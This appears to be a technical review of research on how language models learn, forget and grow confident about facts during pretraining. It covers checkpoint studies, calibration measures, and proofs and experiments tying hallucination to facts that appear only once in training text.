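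| Checkpoint | Trillions of tokens | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 2.7 | 65.9% | 37.8% |
| Ocelot | 3.78 | 67.1% | 38.9% |
| Jellyfish | 4.78 | 67.0% | 50.5% |
| Phoenix | 11.1 | 68.4% | 42.5% |
| Starling | 12.4 | 76.1% | 54.1% |
| Deeper Starling | 12.7 | 76.5% | 54.1% |

Biomedical accuracy rose by nearly 12 points over 1 trillion tokens, fell by 8 over the next 6.3 trillion and then rose by nearly 12 again. The Jellyfish and Starling stages combined a falling learning rate with a richer data mixture, so the table can't show which caused the gains. A smooth curve through these six points would be misleading, so it is safer to mark the stages on the graph and compare checkpoints within one stage. For Olmo 3, that means treating midtraining separately, since it adds instructions to the training text.

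### What a model learns before it can answer factual questions

An early checkpoint may answer a question wrongly because it has difficulty with the task. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks in models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, using about 20 checkpoints per model that covered up to the first trillion tokens of training. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, then simple operations on strings and finding facts in a given passage. Simple world knowledge, such as a country's capital, came later, and multistep arithmetic later still. The order was similar across models, with rank correlations that averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and were never lower than 0.64.

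The similarity depends on using a fixed threshold. It dropped substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a given share of its own best score. A model that never exceeds 10% accuracy reaches half its best score at 5%, which is little evidence of when it learned the task. Truth margins would have the same problem if a researcher dated each fact to the point where its margin reached half its final value. A fact with a final margin of 0.2 would then count as half learned at 0.1, which is well within the noise.

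Their order also suggests checking for copying first. A test with solved examples requires a model to infer the task from the prompt. If the model can't yet do that, low accuracy is only weak evidence that it lacks the fact. Sentence completion without examples reduces this problem.

Early preferences can also come from how common the candidate names are. Chan and colleagues asked models to compare pairs of countries, US states, universities, films and people, with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is much larger, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo-2's training text. At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression to predict which name the model would choose. It used three pieces of information:

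- the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' counts in the text so far;
- the order of the names in the question;
- the logarithm of the ratio between the true values, such as the countries' areas.

They then left out each predictor in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. At first, the models mostly chose the more common name. Later they favoured either the first name or the last, and some finally learned to compare the values. In the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor at the first public checkpoint in 15 of 18 versions of the test. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the right answers doesn't by itself explain the early preference. In the repeated OLMo-2 1B run, frequency was already the best predictor within the first 200 steps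 for most of the comparisons.

On country areas, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did more than favour a position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the true values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the largest model after about 400 billion.

To test whether word frequencies cause the first phase, Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on OLMo-2 text with a small share of comparison sentences added. When they selected text in which all the countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker. As they acknowledge, selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, which may explain part of the effect. The share of comparison sentences made no difference to the first phase, but it determined whether and when the models learned to compare the values. With 0.01% or less, they never did. With 0.1%, they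 began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and with 1%, within the first 1,000.

Comparing two areas is harder than recalling one capital, so factual recall may not follow the same phases. But the result is a good reason to choose distractors carefully. If the true answer is also the more common name, a positive margin at an early checkpoint may reflect only frequency. Pairs such as Canberra and Sydney, where the false answer is more common, are a better test. Frequency also had some influence late in training, when the small models had learned to compare values but were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common name.

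### How calibration changed during Pythia's training

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of calibration over a pretraining run. It tested all eight sizes of Pythia and followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from step 256 to step 143,000, with the step count roughly doubling between checkpoints. The models predicted a random token in held-out text from the Pile, predicted the first token of a named entity in Wikipedia text, and answered MMLU questions with lettered options.

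On ordinary text, calibration improved very early and then stayed good while accuracy kept rising. Expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 for all eight model sizes, with little difference between the smallest and largest. A model can therefore be well calibrated about the next token long before it learns most of what it will eventually know.

Results for entity names depended more on model size and training. Before step 1,000, accuracy was close to zero at every level of confidence, and both accuracy and calibration improved later. This test only partly measures recall, because the surrounding passage often helps to predict the name. The Pile also includes Wikipedia, so the models may have trained on some of the test passages.

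The MMLU results show why calibration should be plotted separately from accuracy. Accuracy stayed close to chance for all the models, but the ECE fell steadily with model size and for most of training. With four options, a model that can only guess is right about 25% of the time, so its calibration improves as its unfounded preferences among the answers weaken and its confidence falls towards 0.25.

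The ECE on MMLU rose again at the final checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but one checkpoint is too little evidence for that. Testing several checkpoints just before the final one would have helped distinguish a lasting rise from noise. The study is useful mainly as history, since later work has tested much stronger base models.

### Facts learned and forgotten between checkpoints

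*LMEnt* comes closest to linking changes in recall to the text a model trained on between two checkpoints. It trained models on English Wikipedia and labelled the entities in each passage, including mentions such as "the team" or "he". Researchers can therefore look up which training steps included both the subject and the answer of a question. *LMEnt* tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. For each interval, it counted how many of the facts in that interval's training text the model had newly learned or forgotten.

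The model both learned and forgot common facts at higher rates than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those that appeared in only one to ten. The developers conclude that frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model learns or forgets a fact.

The model forgot common facts at a higher rate, but it had also learned more of them and so had more to forget. If the rates are shares of all the facts in a group, as the description suggests, common facts could have a higher rate even if the model were equally likely to forget any fact it had learned. Dividing by the number of facts the model knew at the start of each interval would give a fairer comparison. The study also counts only right and wrong answers, so some of the changes may be small shifts between answers that were nearly tied.

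The model learned the most in the last 20,000 steps, even though the learning rate was lowest then. Smaller updates therefore didn't prevent it from picking up facts, and the decay itself may have helped it recall facts from earlier text. Comparing facts that appeared in the last interval's text with similar ones that didn't would help separate these explanations. The peak in learning also varied by relation, falling between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for religions.

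In another test, the prompt stated a false answer before the question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The final model repeated the false answer more often for facts on which it had switched between right and wrong during training. We would expect this if those facts had small truth margins, since mentioning the false answer can then reverse the model's preference. The study didn't measure the margins directly.

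### Does confidence keep pace with knowledge?

A model's confidence in its answer should ideally rise when it learns a fact and fall when it loses it. Wang and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. For the Olmo 3 models, they trained confidence estimators on checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 30% of the first stage and tested them on checkpoints at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three checkpoints in the table above and tested on the last three.

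Each estimator is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 9. For an upper reference point, the researchers trained more estimators directly on the later checkpoints. They also calculated a form of semantic confidence, which needs no extra training, from the probabilities of the model's ten most probable answers instead of from random samples.

A test on all the questions is too easy. Some questions are easy at every checkpoint and others are always hard, so an estimator can do well just by recognising difficult questions. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested only the questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so they adjusted the confidences p₁ and p₂ to take this into account:

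adjusted p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If the two checkpoints have confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the adjusted figure for the first is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. The scores below give the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. They are for TriviaQA:

| Source of confidence | Olmo 3 7B, all | Olmo 3 7B, changed | Marin 8B, all | Marin 8B, changed | Olmo 3 32B, all | Olmo 3 32B, changed |
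|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming later checkpoints are right | 0.530 | 0.627 | 0.547 | 0.783 | 0.548 | 0.712 |
| The model's answer probabilities | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Estimator from early checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.834 | 0.806 | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Estimator from later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.795 | 0.901 | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.827 |

The early estimators still worked well over all the questions, especially for Olmo 3 7B. But on the questions whose answers had changed, the Olmo 3 32B estimator did worse than assuming that the later checkpoint was right. Much of the success on the full set came from questions that stayed easy or hard. When Wang and colleagues reused the confidences from an early checkpoint without looking at the later answers, those confidences still scored 0.83 to 0.85.

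On the changed questions, the models' own answer probabilities did better than the early estimators for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, but slightly worse for Olmo 3 7B. On Jeopardy, a set of quiz-show questions, they had no clear advantage for any of the three models, and for Olmo 3 7B they scored 0.741, compared with 0.821 for the early estimator. With gains and losses weighted equally, the probability of the model's answer was higher at the checkpoint that answered correctly only about 63% to 68% of the time, across the three models and both sets of questions. The estimators trained on the later checkpoints reached about 67% to 75%, so even direct training on those checkpoints left many errors.

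For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, a correction fitted to the early checkpoints reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities from 0.069 to below 0.02, but the score on changed questions stayed about the same.

A weak result on changed questions can occur even when the probabilities are up to date. Suppose a model gives Sydney 0.40 and Canberra 0.35 at one checkpoint, then Canberra 0.42 and Sydney 0.36 at the next. Its answer goes from wrong to right, but its confidence rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. The truth margin moves from −0.13 to +0.15, correctly showing a small change near zero. The set of changed questions probably contains many such cases. Reporting the margins would show how many changes were large enough to count as learning or forgetting.

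The signals that an estimator relies on also develop during training. An estimator trained on Olmo 3 7B at 10% of the run scored 0.870 on the final checkpoint, almost as high as the 0.885 of an estimator trained on that checkpoint. The estimator trained on the final checkpoint scored only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features from early training tend to persist, while later checkpoints add new ones. But the advantage of training on later checkpoints largely disappeared on biomedical questions, so what the estimators learned was partly specific to the subject matter.

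### Where researchers have tracked truth margins

None of these studies tracked the truth margins of natural facts throughout pretraining. Liu, Sun and colleagues and the developers of LMEnt tracked accuracy, Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy and calibration, and Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy and confidence in the model's own answer. Chan and colleagues compared the logits of two candidate answers at every checkpoint, but used them to analyse which answer the model chose. Elhelo and colleagues tracked the probability of the true answer, as Chang and colleagues did for planted facts, but that probability can rise while the margin shrinks.

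Researchers have measured margins over training in other settings. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the average logit difference between the right and wrong name in OLMo-1B rose from −0.220 at step 1,000 to 4.425 at the end of training, while accuracy rose from 44% to 100%. But the model only had to choose between names already in the prompt. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tracks how poisoned text changes a model's beliefs, using the log-probability of a true answer minus that of a false one. The experiments start from a model that has already completed pretraining, so they can't show how the original margins formed.

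*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses real facts and checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, but measures how much more uncertain the model is about its next token after false statements than after true ones. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the probabilities of wrong options in multiple-choice benchmarks, but they aimed to explain why accuracy is hard to predict from training compute.

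Accuracy shows when the margin between the true answer and a false one crosses zero, but not how the margin changed before then. If a model first answers a question correctly at 500 billion tokens, the margin may have been rising since training began, or it may have changed sign within a few thousand steps. The public checkpoints of Pythia and Olmo 3 are enough to distinguish these cases, since the measurement needs only the log-probabilities of the true answer and a fixed false one.

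## Why base models guess on facts they have seen once or never

A model can't learn a truth margin for a fact that its training text neither states nor helps to predict. Birthdays are the usual example, because knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out anyone else's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn. Plausible false statements like these are called hallucinations.

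Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An example of a systematic fact is that 17 is less than 252,395. A model that has learned the rule can get this right without having seen those two numbers together. Most birthdays are arbitrary facts, and so is what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They show that a well-trained base model has to make some false statements about arbitrary facts, even if everything in its training text is true.

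### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The argument uses a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Given a sample, they wanted to know how likely the next item was to be something that hadn't appeared yet. This probability is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate is simple:

missing mass ≈ number of items that appear exactly once ÷ total number of items in the sample

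The Good-Turing estimate works because an item removed from the sample will be missing from the rest only if it was a singleton, meaning it appeared exactly once. The share of singletons is therefore the share of items that would have been new if they had come last. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, describe the estimate as nearly unbiased and calculate how far it is likely to be from the true missing mass.

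Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Albert Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about three little-known people. The singleton rate is 3/10, so about 30% of further statements from the same source should be about people who aren't in the corpus yet. The rate is 30% even though three of the five people appear only once, because it is a share of all statements, including repeats.

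A larger corpus doesn't necessarily have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and many are rare, the share that appears only once often stays about the same as a dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicate text from their corpora, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without a prompt. They assume that each training document contains at most one of the facts in question, that all training statements are true, and that there are far more plausible false statements than true ones. Their most important assumption, regularity, is that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

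They also define calibration for a model that generates statements. The model is calibrated if the statements it generates with any given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source of the training text.

Suppose 20% of new statements from the source are absent from the corpus. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to statements outside the corpus. If it only repeated its training text, it would give too much probability to those statements and none to the new ones. But it has no way to tell which of the missing statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about 20% of what it writes will be false. For at least 99% of possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala prove that:

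hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if the corpus is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

The bound can't be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. It usually repeats statements from the corpus and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the statements not in the corpus. This would be a useless language model, but it shows that calibration alone doesn't force a higher rate.

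### From generating answers to checking them

In 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Georgia Tech, where Vempala teaches, has since announced their *Nature* article, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

In their proof, generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Recognition is a test of labelling statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false, drawn evenly from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can do this if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and reject the rest.

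This classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

- It can accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. The model's error rate therefore includes more than twice what the mistake adds to the misclassification rate.
- It can reject a true statement. Suppose the rejected true statements make up 10% of the training distribution. A calibrated model must give about 10% of its probability to rejected statements. The true ones can take only a little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements.

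Together, these give:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss when the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled together. If δ isn't zero, rescaling would lower the loss, so δ should be small after pretraining. A small δ is a weaker requirement than a low expected calibration error (ECE) because it concerns only one threshold.

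No classifier can tell the right birthday from a wrong one for a person who isn't in the corpus, so any classifier is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives one, so the model's answers about such people are almost all wrong. The missing mass is the share of questions about these people, and the singleton rate estimates it.

The same inequality covers errors that come from a weak model. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to predict "her mind" rather than "his mind". If "He lost it" is an equally common opening, the model makes an error at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

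### When 20% of birthday statements are singletons

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. They conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. For questions with one right answer, their full bound is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose there are 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that would have an error rate of at most about 0.20 in this example. With only 1 million statements and the same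 share of birthdays that appear once, the lower bound would be 0.08 − δ, so the bound is much less informative for a small corpus.

The bound holds even if the model gets every singleton right. The model in the construction remembers every birthday in the corpus, including those it saw once, and errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw. Singletons only indicate how many such people to expect. A real model will probably also get many singletons wrong, since Chang and colleagues found that much of the gain from a single exposure soon fades. Those errors would add to the ones the bound predicts.

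The 20% also depends on how often each person comes up in the questions. The theorem assumes that people come up as often as they do in the training text, where Einstein is far more common than someone mentioned only in a single obituary. If the questions covered everyone equally often, a larger share would be about people who never appear in the training text.

### A false answer doesn't have to be a confident one

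This argument explains why a base model gives some false answers, but not why it would give any of them a high probability.

If someone's birthday isn't in the corpus and all 365 dates are equally likely, a calibrated model can give each date a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%. The date it writes will be wrong 99.7% of the time, but the model is still perfectly calibrated because its confidence in that date was 0.27% and it is right 0.27% of the time. The truth margin over any false date and the runner-up gap are both zero.

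To the reader, a guessed date looks no different from one the model knows, but repeated sampling would reveal the difference. If we drew 20 answers from this distribution, there would be a 59% chance that all 20 dates differed, in which case the semantic confidence would be 0.05. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates fit this pattern, though three answers from a chat model are very little evidence.

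High confidence in false answers is also possible. The three invented models below answer birthday questions, 20% of which are about people they have never seen. The last column is the average training loss on new questions of the same kind:

| What the model does | Confidence, seen people | Confidence, unseen people | Wrong answers | Calibrated? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses evenly over all dates | 1.00 | 0.003 | 20% | Yes | 1.18 |
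| Can't tell seen people from unseen ones | 0.80 | 0.80 | 36% | Yes | 1.68 |
| Picks one date for each unseen person | 1.00 | 0.99 | 20% | No | 2.09 |

For each person, the second model gives one date a probability of 0.80 and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. That date is right for the people it has seen and almost always wrong for the others, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The model is calibrated, but it gives the birthday of someone it has not seen the same confidence as Einstein's. It could lower its loss by learning to recognise which people it has seen.

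The third model makes as many errors as the first, but the theorem doesn't account for them, because the third model's δ of about 0.20 cancels the singleton rate and leaves a lower bound of about zero. Arbitrary facts therefore explain why the first model guesses, but not why the third is overconfident. Zucchet and colleagues found such overconfidence about unseen people in a small model trained repeatedly on the same population. The best way to distinguish these cases in a real base model would be to measure the probability it assigns to its most likely date for people who don't appear in the corpus.

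### Experiments with singleton facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the singleton rate affects hallucination by varying how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had them generate 10,000 new records.

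As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one-half is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the singleton rate.

They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by counting some training records twice. In some cases, repeating 312 of the 5,000 training records, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate while the singleton rate stayed the same. When they repeated every record, the effect disappeared because the relative frequencies were the same as before any repetition.

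Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates led to fewer hallucinations. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and miscalibration rose.

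These results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but they don't show that the models knew more. Miao and Kearns measured the hallucination rate on biographies that the model wrote freely, so the rate could fall because the model wrote more often about people whose biographies had been repeated. That wouldn't help a user who asks about someone else. When Miao and Kearns asked for particular facts, the error rate stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas under ordinary training it continued to fall slowly.

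The results were also less encouraging for GPT-2, the closest of these models to today's base models. Repeating biographies late in training increased hallucination in both sizes of GPT-2. Repeating them at the start reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%. Early repetition didn't change the final hallucination rate of the T5 models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two architectures respond differently to the timing, but they didn't test this explanation directly. All four models were already pretrained, so the experiments can't show how singletons affect confidence over a full pretraining run.

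### Can a model avoid guessing?

A model can avoid false answers by saying "I don't know". For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". This system would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of the training text.

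A base model learns to produce "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. If writers answer a birthday question 90% of the time and say they don't know the other 10%, a calibrated model that has never seen the person's birthday can match those rates, but it still has to spread the 90% over the possible dates. In practice, "I don't know" is probably much rarer than that, since few people start a sentence about someone's birthday without knowing the date. Post-training has to move the model away from the frequencies in its training text if it is to abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage abstaining, as nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

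Real base models aren't perfectly calibrated either, and the lower bound shrinks as miscalibration grows. In the example with 100 million birthday statements, a miscalibration δ of 0.05 would reduce the bound from 0.18 to 0.13. The ECE figures for base models can't be used as δ because they measure something different.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They show that, under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, because almost everything new that it could write is false. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate depends on how much the model innovates and doesn't weaken as the corpus grows.

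The result that innovation leads to some hallucination adds little for ordinary language models, because softmax gives every possible string at least a tiny probability and so they all innovate to some extent. How often a model hallucinates depends on how much of its probability it gives to unseen statements, with hallucinations rare at 0.1% and frequent at 20%. Calibration is useful in the argument because it ties this amount to something we can count in the corpus.

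### Repeated and inferable facts

The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles are listed in several places, such as catalogues, bibliographies and their authors' websites. Few should therefore appear only once in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason that models still do. This fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models give more accurate references, including on topics with little literature.

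Many unseen facts follow patterns. A model may never have read which language a certain Czech novelist wrote in, but Czech is a very good guess. The regularity assumption fails for such facts because some of the missing statements are far more likely to be true than others. Kalai and Vempala accept that models might hallucinate less about these facts.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption with one that leaves room for good guesses. They divide the unseen statements into a small group of plausible candidates and a much larger group that are almost certainly false. If a candidate that the model generates has an average probability γ of being true, then:

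expected true candidates ÷ expected false candidates = γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5, the model produces one true unseen statement for every false one, and with γ = 0.1, it produces one for every nine false ones. The singleton rate still estimates how much probability a calibrated model gives to unseen statements, but some of that probability now goes to true ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models from two families on datasets with different singleton rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The right answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cut-offs. They found that higher singleton rates consistently led to more correct discoveries, and that the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

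A base model's large truth margin can therefore be justified even on a fact it has never seen. For the Czech novelist, related text may justify a probability of 0.95 for Czech and 0.01 for English, a margin of about 4.6. For a stranger's birthday, only the general frequency of birthdays can justify favoring one date over another. The singleton rate alone can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how often facts appear, not how well the rest of the corpus predicts them.

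## How contradictory and confidently worded text shapes confidence

Suppose a training corpus contains 400 statements about a fact, of which 300 give one answer and 100 give another. A model that reproduced these proportions would assign the answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, giving the majority answer a log-probability lead of ln 3, or about 1.10. The truth margin would be +1.10 if the majority answer were correct and −1.10 if the minority answer were correct.

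### When there is only one false answer

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested text that was evenly split between two answers. They continued pretraining four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on short biographies of invented people. A thousand people had one biography each, and another thousand had two that differed only in the person's university or employer. For people with two biographies, each model completed a test sentence with the detail from the second one about half the time. GPT-2 XL also remained uncertain between the two answers, while a version trained on only one biography per person was nearly certain. We would expect roughly these results if the models reproduced the proportions in the text.

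For uneven splits, the closest evidence comes from Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, who trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. In one experiment, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, and the share of incorrect solutions varied:

| Correct and incorrect solutions | Margin if the model matched frequencies | Correct solution preferred |
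|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 47% |
| 40:60 | −0.41 | 28% |
| 30:70 | −0.85 | 15% |
| 20:80 | −1.39 | 10% |

A 3 to 1 majority would fall between the last two rows. The model clearly followed the majority, but less consistently than a perfect frequency matcher, which would have preferred the false solution every time once it was more common. These results come from a model with only 3.5 million parameters, and they show which solution it preferred but not by how much. They support the direction of the prediction but don't confirm the figure of 1.10.

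Krestnikov also changed names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original version of a new paragraph 46% to 49% of the time, so their training gave them no preference for true text over consistently false text.

### Why many different errors make the truth look preferred

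If half the solutions in a corpus are correct, the other half might contain errors that take N different forms. A model that matches these frequencies but can't predict which error a problem will have gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/N to each possible error. The truth margin over any one error is then ln N. With 12 possible errors, the margin is 2.48, even though the model gives half its probability to false solutions.

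The same applies to facts. If the 100 false statements in the first example were spread evenly over four wrong answers, each would have a probability of 0.0625, and the truth margin over each would be ln 12, again 2.48, even though the corpus would be no more accurate. A true answer can even be the most probable when most of the statements are false, for example when 30% of them give the true answer and ten wrong answers have 7% each.

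A true answer with several wordings can look too weak, as *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes. Here the same thing happens to the false answers. The true answer's larger margin over each error helps the model answer correctly, but it isn't evidence that training favors truth over falsehood.

To remove this effect, Krestnikov compares the correct solution with every error that the program generating the text could have produced:

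share of the truth = p(correct) ÷ [p(correct) + sum of p over all possible errors]

With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, a frequency matcher scores exactly 0.5, however many forms the errors take.

### Does training itself favor the truth?

Krestnikov's main experiment used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition the errors were random, with an average of 12 possibilities per problem. In the other, every problem of a type had the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Four models of each size gave these average results:

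| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus | Random errors: correct solution preferred | One false rule: share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

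At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability against the one error in the corpus, or log-odds of 1.24, which is more than a 3 to 1 majority would produce. Against all the possible errors, it had 59.0%, or log-odds of 0.36. Most of the apparent preference for truth therefore came from comparing the correct solution with only one of many possible errors.

Small models give some probability to errors that never occur in their training text, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred false solutions. In a similar test with 18 possible errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters, trained without any incorrect solutions, gave the correct ones only 64% of the probability. The largest model gave them 99.7%. On a second corpus, the largest model's share was 59.4%, and a model with 12 million parameters already preferred correct solutions.

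The correct solutions had no advantage over a single false rule at any model size, except in a separate experiment where the false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. In that experiment, the correct solutions had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters, which Krestnikov can't explain.

The paper's title comes from the idea that a model prefers correct solutions because one set of rules takes less capacity to store than many unrelated errors. The first version's main evidence was an experiment with several false rules. As the number of false rules rose from one to ten, the model's preference for the correct solution rose from 47% to 90%, but the correct solution's share against all possible errors fell from 48% to 39%. In another experiment, a false rule with 64 constants to store instead of one raised the correct solution's share against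 the actual error from 56% to 72%, but did not raise its share against all possible errors. The revised version withdraws the claim that more complicated errors make models favor the truth more strongly, and keeps compression only as a possible interpretation.

The predictability of errors seems to matter more. With models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem and changed the rule for choosing one. When the choice was random, the models gave the correct solution 54% to 57% of the probability on new problems. When one digit in the problem determined the error, which the models could learn to predict, they gave the correct solution 43% to 45%. It was still much more probable than the selected error alone, so the lower share may partly mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic.

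Correct answers can also keep some advantage when errors outnumber them. With two random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a 45% share, compared with 33% if it had only matched their frequency. With four errors for each, the share was 36%, compared with 20%. A model can work out a correct solution from the problem, which makes correct solutions more predictable than random errors. There is little reason to expect a similar advantage for facts such as a stranger's birthday, because the true date is no more predictable than a false one.

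### Why some sources count for more than others

Two claims can appear equally often and still end up with different probabilities. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model on texts about 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave a conflicting set. The researchers then tested which details the model found more probable in short, plain sentences:

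| Comparison | Details from the first style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 64% |
| Scientific report or novel | 62% |
| Newspaper or social media | 61% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 60% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50% |

The model still favored newspapers over novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so a match in style doesn't explain the preference. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with size in the Pythia models and reached 77% at 6.9 billion parameters. It also appeared in two Chinese models. But these percentages don't show how large the margins were.

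Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text go with claims that other texts support. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional texts mostly agreed with the first group. For other people, the model saw only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. After training, the model favored the first group's claims about these people too. When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the preference almost disappeared. The preference appeared even when the only difference between the groups was whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

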